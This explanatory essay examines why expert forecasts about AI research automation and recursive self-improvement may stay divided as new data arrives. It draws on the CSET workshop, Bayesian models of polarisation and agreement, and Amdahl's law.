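# Why expert forecasts about AI self-improvement may not converge even when new empirical data arrives

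## What are the experts trying to forecast, and where do they split?

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to speed up the research and engineering that improve AI systems. It ranges from a programming assistant that completes a researcher's line of code to a laboratory in which AI systems do all the work. Forecasters care about it because better AI systems can do better research, which produces still better AI systems. This loop is called AI self-improvement. If it were strong enough, it could compress years of AI progress into months or less, which researchers call an intelligence explosion.

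Experts disagree about how fast and how far AI self-improvement will go. On the acceleration view, progress will be rapid and will lead to systems far more capable than people. On the plateau view, progress will be slower and will level off while human experts are still better in some key areas. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) concluded from a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that new data may not settle the disagreement, because each side interprets data through its own assumptions about how AI research works. If they are right, people who wait for the evidence before acting may find that experts are still divided when it arrives.

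### What AI research consists of

The companies that build the most advanced models employ research scientists and research engineers. Scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve scarce computing power. Engineers write and debug the code for experiments, keep the experiments from crashing, and collect or generate data. Toner and colleagues, who use this division, add that the two jobs overlap and that a company also has to raise money, hire people and obtain computers.

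Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, spoke to eight researchers, whose descriptions suggested that forming hypotheses is vital but takes little time. Even the senior researchers spent far more time coding and debugging. A machine that could do only the engineering might therefore take over most of a researcher's working week without affecting the direction of the research.

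AI systems had reached roughly that position by mid-2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark) reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of its merged code in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Claude could match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but it still lagged far behind them in choosing what to aim for. The human share of the work has kept shrinking since. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic figures showing that the share of research and development work AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

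### How the feedback loop would work

The mathematician I. J. Good set out the classic version of the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design even better ones, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

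Good's argument starts with a machine that already outperforms everyone, but later versions start at an earlier point. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) set the critical threshold at AI that can replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. According to Chan and colleagues, AI systems would then enlarge the effective research workforce as they got better and faster at research, and that workforce would build better systems, which would enlarge it again. The same researchers estimate that, once AI systems reach expert level at running costs like today's, a single leading developer's computers could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, while such companies now employ thousands of people. Most of the debate concerns software, because a lab can put an improved model to work almost immediately,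 while producing better chips usually means waiting years for factories.

Earlier technologies also had feedback loops, such as better chips running better chip-design tools, but these did not cause runaway progress. Chan and colleagues reply that AI could do a much larger share of the work of producing its successor. They also list factors that could slow the loop: new ideas get harder to find, experiments need computing power and data, some tasks may be hard to automate, and a large training run can take three months or more.

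Because of these obstacles, Good's "unquestionably" does not follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that progress accelerates on its own if a 1% gain in AI software efficiency raises the flow of further improvements by more than 1%, with the number of human researchers and the stock of computers held fixed. If the flow rises by less than 1%, progress dies out, even when AI does all the research.

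### Four forecasts that travel under one name

A question like "will AI self-improvement take off?" combines at least four others. How much of AI research will machines take over? Will progress then speed up? Where would it stop? And how would it affect the world outside the AI companies?

Automation and acceleration can each occur without the other. Full automation brings no acceleration if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough. Anthropic describes a future in which people still set research directions but efficiency gains compound anyway, and Favaro and Clark think this future is the most likely on current evidence. In the critical essay *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) reports an estimate by the evaluation nonprofit METR that Anthropic's benchmark scores improved as much in one year as they once would have in two. That is an acceleration,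 but it does not show whether the pace would keep rising without more people and more chips.

Acceleration also doesn't show how capable AI will eventually become. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the strength of the feedback can change as systems improve, so acceleration that is self-sustaining at one moment may be temporary. One forecaster could expect two years of very rapid progress followed by a halt near the level of top human experts, while another could expect steady progress that ends far above that level. The limit may also differ by skill. For example, AI might far exceed people at coding but never do so at business strategy.

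Experts also disagree about how readily AI's ability to do AI research would carry over to other fields. Some people at the CSET workshop found it self-evident that AI good enough to do AI research would be good at most other things. Others thought that each new field would first require costly data collection. The answer depends largely on how many examples a system needs to learn an unfamiliar task, and on whether a field advances only through sequential trial and error. Favaro and Clark, who take full automation seriously, concede that no amount of intelligence can reveal the effects of taking a drug for decades before those decades have passed.

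Experts start to disagree at a fairly definite point along this chain. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The interviewees largely agreed that AI would grow from a coding assistant into an autonomous developer of AI, but their predictions diverged after that. Staff at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path, whereas academics more often saw major obstacles. Only two of the 25 clearly dismissed the possibility of self-improvement. The sample was not random (182 people received invitations, and some of the participants had published on this subject), so the proportions are weak evidence about AI researchers in general.

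Compared with Owen's interviews, though, these suggest that the disagreement has moved from engineering to research judgement. In 2024, the eight researchers Owen interviewed differed mainly over when AI would automate engineering. Two of them expected agents to carry out experiments from plain-language descriptions within five years, and agents were doing so in under two. By 2025, fifteen of Field and colleagues' interviewees were distinguishing between carrying out research and coming up with ideas, and they often expected ideas to be harder to automate. Evidence seems to have settled part of the earlier disagreement, but there was less evidence about research judgement.

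### One phrase, several meanings

Some of the disagreement is over the meaning of "recursive self-improvement", the usual name for the loop. In a 2026 note for METR, the researchers Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham compare how people define it. All the definitions involve some feedback from what models can do to how fast models improve. Andrej Karpathy, Elon Musk and others apply the phrase to any such feedback. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, reserves it for feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth, while Favaro and Clark reserve it for fully autonomous development. Whitfill and Cunningham stopped using the phrase in a technical sense and instead ask about "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that AI can keep speeding up AI progress without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs.

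Whether recursive self-improvement has begun can depend on how it is defined. In May 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that Anthropic was seeing early signs of AI speeding up AI research, and called this recursive self-improvement. A month later, Favaro and Clark defined the phrase as an AI system designing and developing its own successor, and wrote "We are not there yet". The two statements are compatible because they use different definitions. Clark has since distinguished a "maximalist" version from a "prosaic" one in a newsletter quoted in Cunningham's *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), along with about thirty other publications. Some definitions are stricter. In *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, Lermen complains that the phrase has drifted from its 2008 meaning, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised it, used it for a system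 that rewrites the algorithm it runs on. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) requires gains to continue along a whole sequence of systems, each helping to produce the next.

The meaning of "intelligence explosion" also varies. Chan and colleagues mean years of progress in months or less. Cunningham and colleagues mean that capabilities go to infinity in finite time, which describes how an equation behaves. Field and colleagues gave their interviewees a definition that refers to exponential growth, but in the economists' models, exponential growth with fixed inputs is the borderline between growth that slows and growth that accelerates. A researcher could therefore consistently expect an explosion as the interviewers define it while rejecting the economists' version.

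Better definitions would not end the dispute, however. Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI*, complains that people debate thresholds without tying them to specific, measurable tasks, but he also argues for a view he calls "lossy self-improvement". He thinks that the research AI can automate is too narrow to outpace the exponentially rising cost of better models, that adding more agents in parallel brings diminishing returns, and that AI can do little about resource shortages or politics. Someone who shares all his definitions can still think these empirical claims are false.

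### The CSET workshop and its finding

CSET held its closed workshop over a day and a half in July 2025, with researchers, policy experts and forecasters from leading AI companies, government, academia and civil society. Prominent members of both camps attended, including Thomas Larsen and Sayash Kapoor. Larsen co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated AI research leads quickly to superintelligence. Kapoor wrote *AI as Normal Technology* with Arvind Narayanan, and they expect AI to change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did.

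The participants agreed that companies already use their best models to help build the next ones, and most expected the practice to grow. They broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and warrants preparation now, but differed widely on how likely it is. They also wanted better indicators of how far automation has gone, and generally favoured more openness from the companies, but did not agree on how much the law should require.

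Experts with strong views about the future mostly expected AI progress either to accelerate or to plateau, and the two groups kept talking past each other. Toner and colleagues attribute this to different mental models of how automation proceeds, and they sketch four such models.

Their main finding is about how people learn from evidence. A forecaster's prior is the probability she gives a claim before seeing a particular piece of evidence. Updating means revising that probability after seeing it. She should raise the probability if the evidence is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Good was committed to this way of reasoning. According to Gizmodo, he gave the existence of God a small positive probability so that he could still learn from new data, since no evidence can change the mind of someone who starts out certain.

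Experts at the workshop could reasonably read the same evidence in different ways. Toner and colleagues give the example of models that struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. To someone who expects slow progress, this looks like a sign of limited general intelligence. Someone who expects fast progress can blame poor software tools and predict that the models will catch up quickly once the tools improve. The two sides also differ over the growing share of research tasks that AI can do. The acceleration side expects each automated task to speed up the automation of the rest. The plateau side suspects that these tasks were the ones that were easy to specify and check, so automating them quickly only brings the slowdown sooner. Each side has a reason to think that later events will fit its forecast. New data therefore "may be insufficient to resolve conflicting perspectives", and it may be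 hard to detect an intelligence explosion, or rule one out, in advance.

The conclusion that forecasts may not converge is tentative. Toner and colleagues drew it from listening to a discussion. They did not record anyone's probabilities before and after new evidence, and the two clusters leave out participants who had no strong view. Still, writers on each side have described the gap in much the same way. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, calls the disagreement "paradigmatic". Narayanan and Kapoor write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that it is hard to understand one worldview while committed to another. Naam (2026) was still arguing the sceptic's case in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* more than a year after the workshop.

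Larsen, Kapoor and the researcher Nicholas Carlini spent part of the workshop looking for near-term predictions on which the camps strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the joint essay that grew out of the attempt, appeared in Asterisk in November 2025. It says that the two camps disagree "wildly" about the long run but that their forecasts for the next few years largely overlap. For instance, both expected AI to match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks soon. Anthropic reports that by June 2026 models had reached the top of SWE-bench, a standard test of software engineering. Both camps had expected this, so it gave neither much reason to change its views.

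## How can reasonable people see the same evidence and stay apart?

Forecasters can use Bayes' rule, the standard theory of how probabilities should change with evidence, to work out how far a new finding should move their estimates. Under this rule, two people can learn of the same finding, reason correctly and still not come closer together.

### Bayes' rule, with two forecasters

The rule is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.6 corresponds to odds of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. In this form the rule is:

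posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

A person's prior odds express how probable she thinks a claim is before seeing the evidence, and her posterior odds express how probable she thinks it is afterward. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio above 1 raises her probability, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

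Take two imaginary forecasters, Alice and Bob, and the claim that AI self-improvement will make progress accelerate sharply. Alice gives this a probability of 0.6 and Bob gives it 0.1. A finding arrives that both consider twice as likely if acceleration is coming as if it is not. Alice's odds double from 1.5 to 3, which is a probability of 0.75. Bob's double from 1/9 to 2/9, which is 0.18. If more findings of the same strength follow, their probabilities change like this:

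| Findings so far | Alice (ratio of 2) | Bob, if he accepts a ratio of 2 | Bob, if he thinks the ratio is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.10 |

If Bob accepts the ratio of 2, ten findings almost close the gap between the two. But the gap grows at first, from 50 percentage points to 57, even though they agree about what the finding means. Someone who checked after one finding might wrongly conclude that evidence was driving them apart.

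The ten findings also have to be independent, meaning that if you already knew whether acceleration was coming, learning one finding wouldn't help you predict the others. Ten benchmark scores that all rose because of the same improvement in training might provide little more evidence than one.

In the last column, Bob thinks the findings are equally likely either way, so he stays at 0.1 forever while Alice becomes almost certain. Neither has made an arithmetic mistake. The disagreement can last a long time even if Bob is less extreme. If he thought each finding favoured acceleration by a ratio of only 1.1, ten of them would take him to 0.22, and he would need 24 to get past even odds. A low likelihood ratio can keep Bob from agreeing indefinitely, whereas a low prior alone delays him by only a few findings.

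### How one finding can move two people in opposite directions

The ratio a person gives to a finding usually depends on their other beliefs, so Bob's ratio of 1 isn't necessarily a sign of stubbornness. An auxiliary assumption is a background belief that determines what a person takes a piece of evidence to show.

Suppose that the evidence, E, is that AI does the coding while humans still set the direction of research. This is roughly how Anthropic described its own work in mid-2026. Let T be the assumption that the remaining work is of the same kind as the work that AI has already automated. Alice and Bob agree on how likely E is in each of four situations. The numbers are invented:

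| Probability of E | Acceleration is coming | Acceleration is not coming |
|---|---|---|
| T is true | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| T is false | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The reasoning behind the table might go as follows. If all the work is of one kind and acceleration is coming, AI would naturally pass through a stage where it has mastered coding but not yet setting direction. If all the work is of one kind but acceleration isn't coming, AI would probably have struggled with coding too. If setting direction is a different kind of work, acceleration would require AI that is good at it, and we would expect some sign of that ability by now. If setting direction is different and acceleration isn't coming, we would expect E, because AI has done the easy part and got stuck on the hard part.

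Alice and Bob also agree that T by itself has no bearing on whether acceleration is coming, but Alice gives T a probability of 0.9 and Bob gives it 0.1. For Alice, the probability of E is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.56, if acceleration is coming, and 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 0.33, if it is not. Her likelihood ratio is about 1.7, so she raises her probability of acceleration from 0.6 to 0.72. For Bob, the same probabilities are 0.24 and 0.57. His ratio is about 0.42, so he lowers his probability of acceleration from 0.1 to 0.045.

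The direction of these changes depends on each person's view of T, not on their prior opinion about acceleration. With this table, anyone who gives T a probability above 4/7 should count E in favour of acceleration, and anyone below 4/7 should count it against. If Alice kept her prior of 0.6 but shared Bob's view of T, she would fall to 0.39. If Bob shared Alice's view of T, he would rise to 0.16. The finding also makes each of them more confident in their existing view of T, moving Alice's probability from 0.90 to 0.92 and Bob's from 0.10 to 0.06. Each held a combination of beliefs under which E was fairly likely, so seeing E makes that combination more probable.

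Belief polarisation occurs when two people with opposing views see the same data and both become more confident. Many psychologists have treated it as plainly irrational. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, worked out when it can follow from correct reasoning. In one of their examples, two spectators glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. The spectator who believes Smith is playing white concludes that Smith is the better player, while the one who believes Smith is playing black concludes that Jones is.

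In their general analysis, Jern and colleagues assume that two people agree on how the factors affect one another and differ only in how probable they think the starting factors are. Their beliefs can never move in opposite directions if every background factor affects the data only through the hypothesis. They can if some factor affects the data in another way, as T does in the table and the colour of Smith's pieces does in the chess game.

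This result also applies when people move towards each other. If Alice and Bob agreed on every likelihood ratio, a single finding could never raise Bob's probability while lowering Alice's. So a single finding can move both camps towards each other only if their background beliefs differ, and those same differences can also push them apart.

Opposite movement doesn't require finely tuned numbers either. Jern and colleagues generated random probabilities for three networks in which it was possible, running 20,000 trials in each simulation. The two simulated people moved further apart in between 5% and 12% of trials. Those percentages come from abstract models and don't measure how often real experts polarise, but they do show that the table above isn't a freak case.

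### Whether more data would bring them together

A theorem that the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 suggests that Alice and Bob may only need more time to agree. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* describes the theorem in terms of two people who watch the same endless stream of observations but start with different priors about it. If neither gives zero probability to an event that the other thinks possible, both should be certain that their forecasts of the rest of the stream will eventually merge. Mathematicians call this condition absolute continuity. Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, explain it as agreement about which events are possible.

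The condition is stricter than it sounds, because it covers events that involve the whole infinite stream. Suppose one person is certain a coin lands heads 50% of the time, and another is certain it lands heads 60% of the time. Both think any finite run of flips is possible, but each rules out the long-run frequency the other expects, so their forecasts will never merge.

When both people keep an open mind about the coin, its flips do bring them together. QuantEcon simulates a sceptic who starts out expecting heads about 11% of the time and an optimist who expects it about 89% of the time. The coin actually lands heads 65% of the time. After 600 flips, their forecasts for the next flip differ by only about one percentage point. Their forecasts about the whole future of the sequence are slower to merge. The largest difference between their probabilities for any event in that future falls from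 0.99 to 0.23. (For a coin with a fixed bias, the guarantee of merging comes from a different theorem, but the behaviour is the same.)

The theorem covers forecasts of future observations, but Alice and Bob disagree about a hypothesis. Suppose that findings like E keep arriving, each with the probabilities in the table, and that nobody can observe T directly. Two explanations fit the findings equally well because both give every new finding a probability of 0.6: acceleration is coming and T is true, or acceleration is not coming and T is false. The data will eventually rule out the other two combinations but can't distinguish between these two. Alice began with 0.54 on the first explanation and 0.04 on the second, so her probability of acceleration ends up at 0.93. Bob began with 0.01 and 0.81, so his ends up at 0.01.

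At that point they agree perfectly about what they will see next, as Blackwell and Dubins proved, but they disagree about acceleration more than when they started. This resembles Larsen and Kapoor's position after the CSET workshop, when their forecasts for the next few years were similar but their long-run expectations were very different. If acceleration happens, the stream will eventually include findings that only acceleration can explain, and Bob will change his mind, but too late for people who wanted a forecast.

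Observing T directly would resolve the disagreement much sooner. If Alice and Bob learned that T was true, both would treat each finding like E as favouring acceleration by a ratio of 2, and if they learned that it was false, both would treat each one as counting against acceleration by a ratio of 3. Either way they would converge, and the first few informative results about T could help more than any number of further results like E.

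### How a little doubt can prevent agreement

In the example, Alice and Bob have strong and opposite views about T. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, prove that Alice and Bob are not guaranteed to agree in the end, even if each is nearly certain how to interpret the evidence and their interpretations are nearly the same.

In the usual model of learning, people know how often each signal appears in each state of the world, so they can infer the state from the long-run frequency of signals. Acemoglu and colleagues add a small amount of doubt about these frequencies. Their main example has two possible states, and each person is almost sure what share of signals will point to the true one. Suppose one person expects a share very close to 75% and the other expects one very close to 76%. Each also leaves a small probability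 that the signals are uninformative and any frequency could turn up.

If the share turns out to be 75%, the first person concludes that she has learned the true state. But 75% is just outside the narrow range the second person expected, so the most likely explanation left to him is that the signals are uninformative, and he returns to his prior. Before any data arrive, each is nearly certain that they will learn the truth and the other will not. If their priors were 1/3 and 2/3, their final probabilities will differ by about 1/3 or more for every possible share, no matter how small their doubts become.

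A milder form of this behaviour is common sense. The same economists give the example of inspectors who look for radioactive residue in a country they suspect of running a secret nuclear weapons programme. Residue at three sites would be close to proof, but if the inspectors found it everywhere, they would begin to suspect their instruments. A forecaster who doubts that benchmarks measure research ability could likewise treat a few impressive scores as evidence of rapid progress, but perfect scores on everything as a sign that the benchmarks are too easy.

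Acemoglu and colleagues' theorem shows that, for every standard model of learning, some small doubt destroys agreement. Other small doubts do no harm, and two people with exactly the same doubts and the same prior will still agree. In one family of cases, people end up close together if the probability they give to a surprising frequency falls very quickly as the surprise gets larger, as in a normal distribution. If it falls slowly, as in the heavy-tailed Pareto distribution, a substantial disagreement remains. Heavy tails arise naturally when people are unsure of their own models, which fairly describes anyone forecasting an unprecedented event.

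The economists also prove that when the doubts are small enough, and the model without them leads to agreement, the two people's beliefs will be close for a long time before they diverge. So a period of agreement among forecasters is weaker evidence of permanent agreement than it seems.

### What they could learn from each other

Alice and Bob could also treat each other's opinions as evidence. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that two people with the same priors must have the same posterior for an event if their posteriors for it are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's posterior, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end. The result holds even if their information is completely different.

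Aumann gives the example of a coin of unknown bias. Two people each toss it once in private. One sees heads and gives heads a probability of 2/3 on the next toss, while the other sees tails and gives heads 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many times the other has tossed the coin, one exchange may not be enough for them to agree. But Aumann shows that if they keep announcing their revised probabilities, they will end up with the same number.

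In a passage from *Are Disagreements Honest?* quoted by Econlib, Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson infer that honest disagreement is impossible in theory, but add that the original result needed many strong assumptions. The most important one for Alice and Bob is that they share a prior. Aumann's theorem concerns people with the same prior and different information, whereas Blackwell and Dubins dealt with people who have different priors and the same information. AI researchers may well differ in both their priors and their information.

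Whether Alice and Bob should reach agreement by talking therefore depends on why they started at 0.6 and 0.1. The economist John Harsanyi argued that rational people assign different probabilities only when they have different information. On that view, Alice may have seen unpublished results at an AI company and Bob may have spent years watching other technologies disappoint, and an honest exchange of opinions should eventually close the gap. If they would differ even with identical information, the theorem doesn't apply to them. Aumann noted that people who respect each other often disagree heartily, and that this might count against Harsanyi's view. He didn't consider it conclusive, because each person might think the other is systematically biased.

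### Is it just bias?

People often think their opponents interpret evidence in a biased way, and the best-known experiment on the subject seems to support them. In 1979 the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper asked supporters and opponents of the death penalty to read about two fictional studies, one suggesting that it deters crime and the other that it doesn't. Afterwards the supporters reported believing more strongly in deterrence and the opponents less strongly. Participants also rated the study that agreed with them as more convincing and better conducted. The psychologists called this biased assimilation. Ross and a co-author later described polarisation as "in contrast to any normative strategy imaginable".

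Jern and colleagues imagined a supporter who gives deterrence a probability of 0.8. She also thinks that most experts disagree with her, and that when experts are wrong, their expectations distort their results. She can then put the unwelcome study down to the researchers' prejudice, but the welcome study is harder to explain away. With their numbers, the two conflicting studies together raise her probability to about 0.88. The probability held by an opponent with the opposite beliefs would fall by the same amount. Jern and colleagues claim only that the experiment can't rule out that participants reasoned like this, because nobody asked them what they assumed about researchers.

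It is also unclear how much polarisation there is to explain. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the death-penalty procedure with nearly 700 people, but randomly varied whether both reports supported deterrence, both opposed it, or one took each side. Among people who started with moderate views, each supporting report raised belief in deterrence by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, and each opposing report lowered it by about the same amount. After adjusting for personal characteristics, the estimates for liberals, moderates and conservatives all moved in the direction of the evidence, although several were too imprecise to distinguish from zero. In a separate experiment on gun control, one subgroup showed a slight backlash, but it was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

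This is good evidence against the idea that people generally refuse to change their minds when they meet unwelcome facts, but it is weaker evidence about AI experts. Members of the public who read a short report about murder rates probably agree on what it implies, so their views move in the same direction, as Alice's and Bob's did in the first example, where they shared a likelihood ratio. Specialists who have spent years developing rival accounts of how research works are more likely to disagree about what a result implies.

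Even where people do polarise, bias can mean two different things, which Kelly (2008) separates in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*. A dogmatist reasons that since her view is true, any evidence against it must be misleading, so she ignores it. This reasoning can't be right, because it would make her final opinion depend on the order in which she met the evidence. If she consulted two equally reliable authorities who contradicted each other, she would believe whichever one she consulted first.

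According to Kelly, people in the polarisation experiments instead pay more attention to unwelcome evidence than to welcome evidence, and the flaws they find in it are often real. He compares two versions of Plato's character Cebes, both of whom doubt that the soul is immortal and hear Socrates argue that it is. The first rejects the argument merely because he already believes its conclusion is false. The second, because of his doubts, examines it so closely that he finds a subtle equivocation. Only the second has a good reason to reject the argument, and it is just as good as it would be if a believer in immortality had found the flaw.

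The same thing happens with explanations. Suppose a state with the death penalty has fewer murders than its neighbour. A believer in deterrence is likely to accept deterrence as the explanation and stop there. A sceptic will look for other explanations and may find a plausible one. Kelly points out that how strongly a fact supports a hypothesis depends on which rival explanations a person knows about. A sceptic who has found one is therefore right to give deterrence less credit than the believer does.

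AI forecasters could easily diverge in this way. When models fail, forecasters who expect acceleration have a motive to look for a fixable cause, such as the poor software tools that came up at the CSET workshop. Those who expect a plateau have a motive to ask, when models succeed, whether the task was unusually easy to check. Both searches can turn up true and relevant facts. But a forecaster who knows she has looked much harder for flaws in the evidence she dislikes should suspect that the evidence she likes has flaws she hasn't found, and be less confident than her list of known flaws would suggest.

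### Telling bias from differing assumptions

One person's bias can look like another person's background knowledge, but a constraint that the philosopher Kevin Dorst explains in *Rational Polarization* can help distinguish them. Whatever her background beliefs, a standard Bayesian's present opinion has to match her own estimate of her future rational opinion. She can expect to change her mind, but not in a particular direction, because she should already have adjusted her opinion for any shift she expects.

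In the earlier example, Alice gives E a probability of 0.47. Her probability of acceleration, now 0.60, will rise to 0.72 if E occurs and must fall to 0.50 if it doesn't, because the average of the two, weighted by how likely each outcome is, has to equal 0.60. Bob's falls to 0.045 if E occurs and must rise to 0.16 if it doesn't. Before the result is known, one can ask each of them how probable it is and what they would believe in either case. If Alice says that success would make her more confident of acceleration and that failure would also make her more confident, or no less confident, her beliefs are inconsistent whatever auxiliary assumptions she makes.

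Standard Bayesians can't predict which way their own opinions will shift, but many people may be able to. In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, Dorst argues that opinions often move in predictable directions as people sort themselves into like-minded groups. A graduate student, for example, might predict that five years at an AI company would make her more confident of acceleration, and that five years in a university department would make her less so. Different background beliefs can explain why two people respond to the same result in opposite ways, but not why someone can predict her own shift in advance. Dorst thinks predictable polarisation can still be rational, but he has to give up the standard Bayesian assumptions to defend that view.

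A second test is to change the auxiliary assumption and see whether the response to the evidence changes too. Jern and colleagues did this with 417 people, who judged which of two classes of disease a patient had. Everyone first saw a chart of how common four diseases were, two from each class. Most then saw two test results that pointed to diseases in different classes. In one condition, the chart gave people good reason to dismiss the result that went against their first diagnosis, so they should have become more confident. In another, it gave them reason to become less confident. A control group saw results that showed only the class of disease, so their confidence should not have changed.

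When the researchers reminded people that the two tests couldn't both be accurate, 43% of those who should have become more confident did, compared with 22% in the control group. Of those who should have become less confident, 63% did, compared with 39% of the controls. Without the reminder, the differences were in the same direction, but the most common response among people who should have become more confident was to become less confident. People's assumptions affected how they responded to conflicting evidence, but many people still responded wrongly. Real disputes probably involve both differing assumptions and mistakes. *Rational Irrationality*, which applies the same kind of network to beliefs about climate change, fits the models to experimental data to identify which factors contribute to polarisation.

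The same approach would work on AI forecasters. If their assumptions cause the split, people who give T the same probability should respond to a new result in the same direction, whichever camp they belong to. If bias causes it, their responses should depend on their camp even when they agree about T. Someone who blames poor tools for a model's failures should also be willing to say in advance how much confidence she would lose if the tools improved and the failures continued. Without such answers, the CSET workshop's description of two camps talking past each other fits either explanation.

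## Which assumptions about AI research do the two sides make?

In the example of Alice and Bob, whether a finding counted for or against acceleration depended on one assumption about the work left for humans. The real dispute involves several such assumptions, which Toner and colleagues illustrate with four simple models of how automation might proceed. The models differ on whether AI can take over all of AI research and what happens to the pace of progress if it does. More than one model could be partly right.

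### Two models in which AI keeps taking over the work

In the explosive version of what Toner and colleagues call the productivity-multiplier model, AI first does a small part of the research and speeds up the whole by perhaps 20%. Better systems then handle more complex tasks, and research runs 10 times faster than it would with people alone, then 100 times, then 1,000. Some tasks are hard to automate at first, but research is now moving so fast that these obstacles are soon overcome. By the end, people play almost no part in the research and barely understand it, and AI is far more capable than they are.

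This model assumes that no task stays out of AI's reach for long and that each round of research produces enough improvement to drive the next. The version in which progress stalls drops the second assumption. AI still does more and more of the work, but the extra research yields too little, and capabilities level off fairly early. A company might have a million automated researchers and find that the remaining ideas are worth very little, or that most of the researchers are waiting for computing power to run their experiments.

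AI would do a growing share of research whether self-improvement led to an intelligence explosion or petered out, so that share alone can't distinguish the two outcomes. The rise in the share of Anthropic's research that AI completes with only high-level supervision is therefore consistent with both. The outcomes differ in how much improvement a given amount of research produces, which economists have tried to estimate from past data.

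### Amdahl's law and the remaining work

Plateau forecasters often argue instead that AI will never do all the research. They appeal to Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out how much faster a program will run if they speed up only part of it. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

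Suppose a research project takes 100 days and AI can do 90 days' worth of the work a hundred times faster. Those 90 days shrink to 0.9, but the other 10 remain, so the project takes 10.9 days and runs about 9 times faster. If AI can speed up 99 of the 100 days by the same factor, the project takes just under two days and runs about 50 times faster.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if that share runs 100 times faster | Overall speed-up if that share takes no time at all |
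|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 50 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 91 | 1,000 |

If AI does 90% of the work 100 times faster, the overall speed-up is 9.2, and making AI infinitely fast raises it only to 10. Extending AI to 99% of the work, still at 100 times the speed, raises the overall speed-up to 50. The argument therefore depends on how much of the work AI does not handle and whether AI can keep reducing that share.

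In the CSET report's Amdahl's law model, some of the work of AI research is never automated. AI might write the code and run the experiments, for example, but be unable to devise whole new research programmes or operate data centres. Progress therefore stays at a manageable pace, and people remain closely involved.

The acceleration side accepts that faster coding alone would speed up AI research only modestly. In *Takeoff Forecast*, the technical supplement to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimate that a "superhuman coder" that made the coding about 100 times faster would make research as a whole only about 5 times faster, because people would still have to wait for experiments, interpret the results and decide what to try next. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect much larger speedups from later systems, estimating 25 times for an AI that can do the whole job of the best human researcher,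 250 times for one that is vastly better at research than any person, and 2,000 times for superintelligence.

Amdahl's law rules out a 25-fold speed-up if more than 4% of the work is still done at human speed. For a 2,000-fold speed-up the limit is 0.05%, or about one hour in a 2,000-hour working year. Steve Newman, who helped produce the CSET report, objected in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* that forecasts of such speed-ups amount to "pricing to perfection". AI research includes cleaning data, designing evaluations, managing training runs and testing for safety, and Newman thought some of these were bound to be harder to automate than others.

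Kokotajlo and Lifland had anticipated part of this objection. Amdahl's law assumes that AI does the same work faster, but AI might also choose better work. Suppose that researchers spend half their time choosing experiments and half carrying them out, and AI can help only with the choosing. If choosing took no time, they could run twice as many experiments. If each experiment was also three times as informative, progress would be six times faster, even though each experiment took as long to carry out as before. Newman replied that this works when progress is the product of two factors, but real research has many parts, and they can't all make up for one another. Choosing experiments well is also an advanced skill, which AI would probably acquire late.

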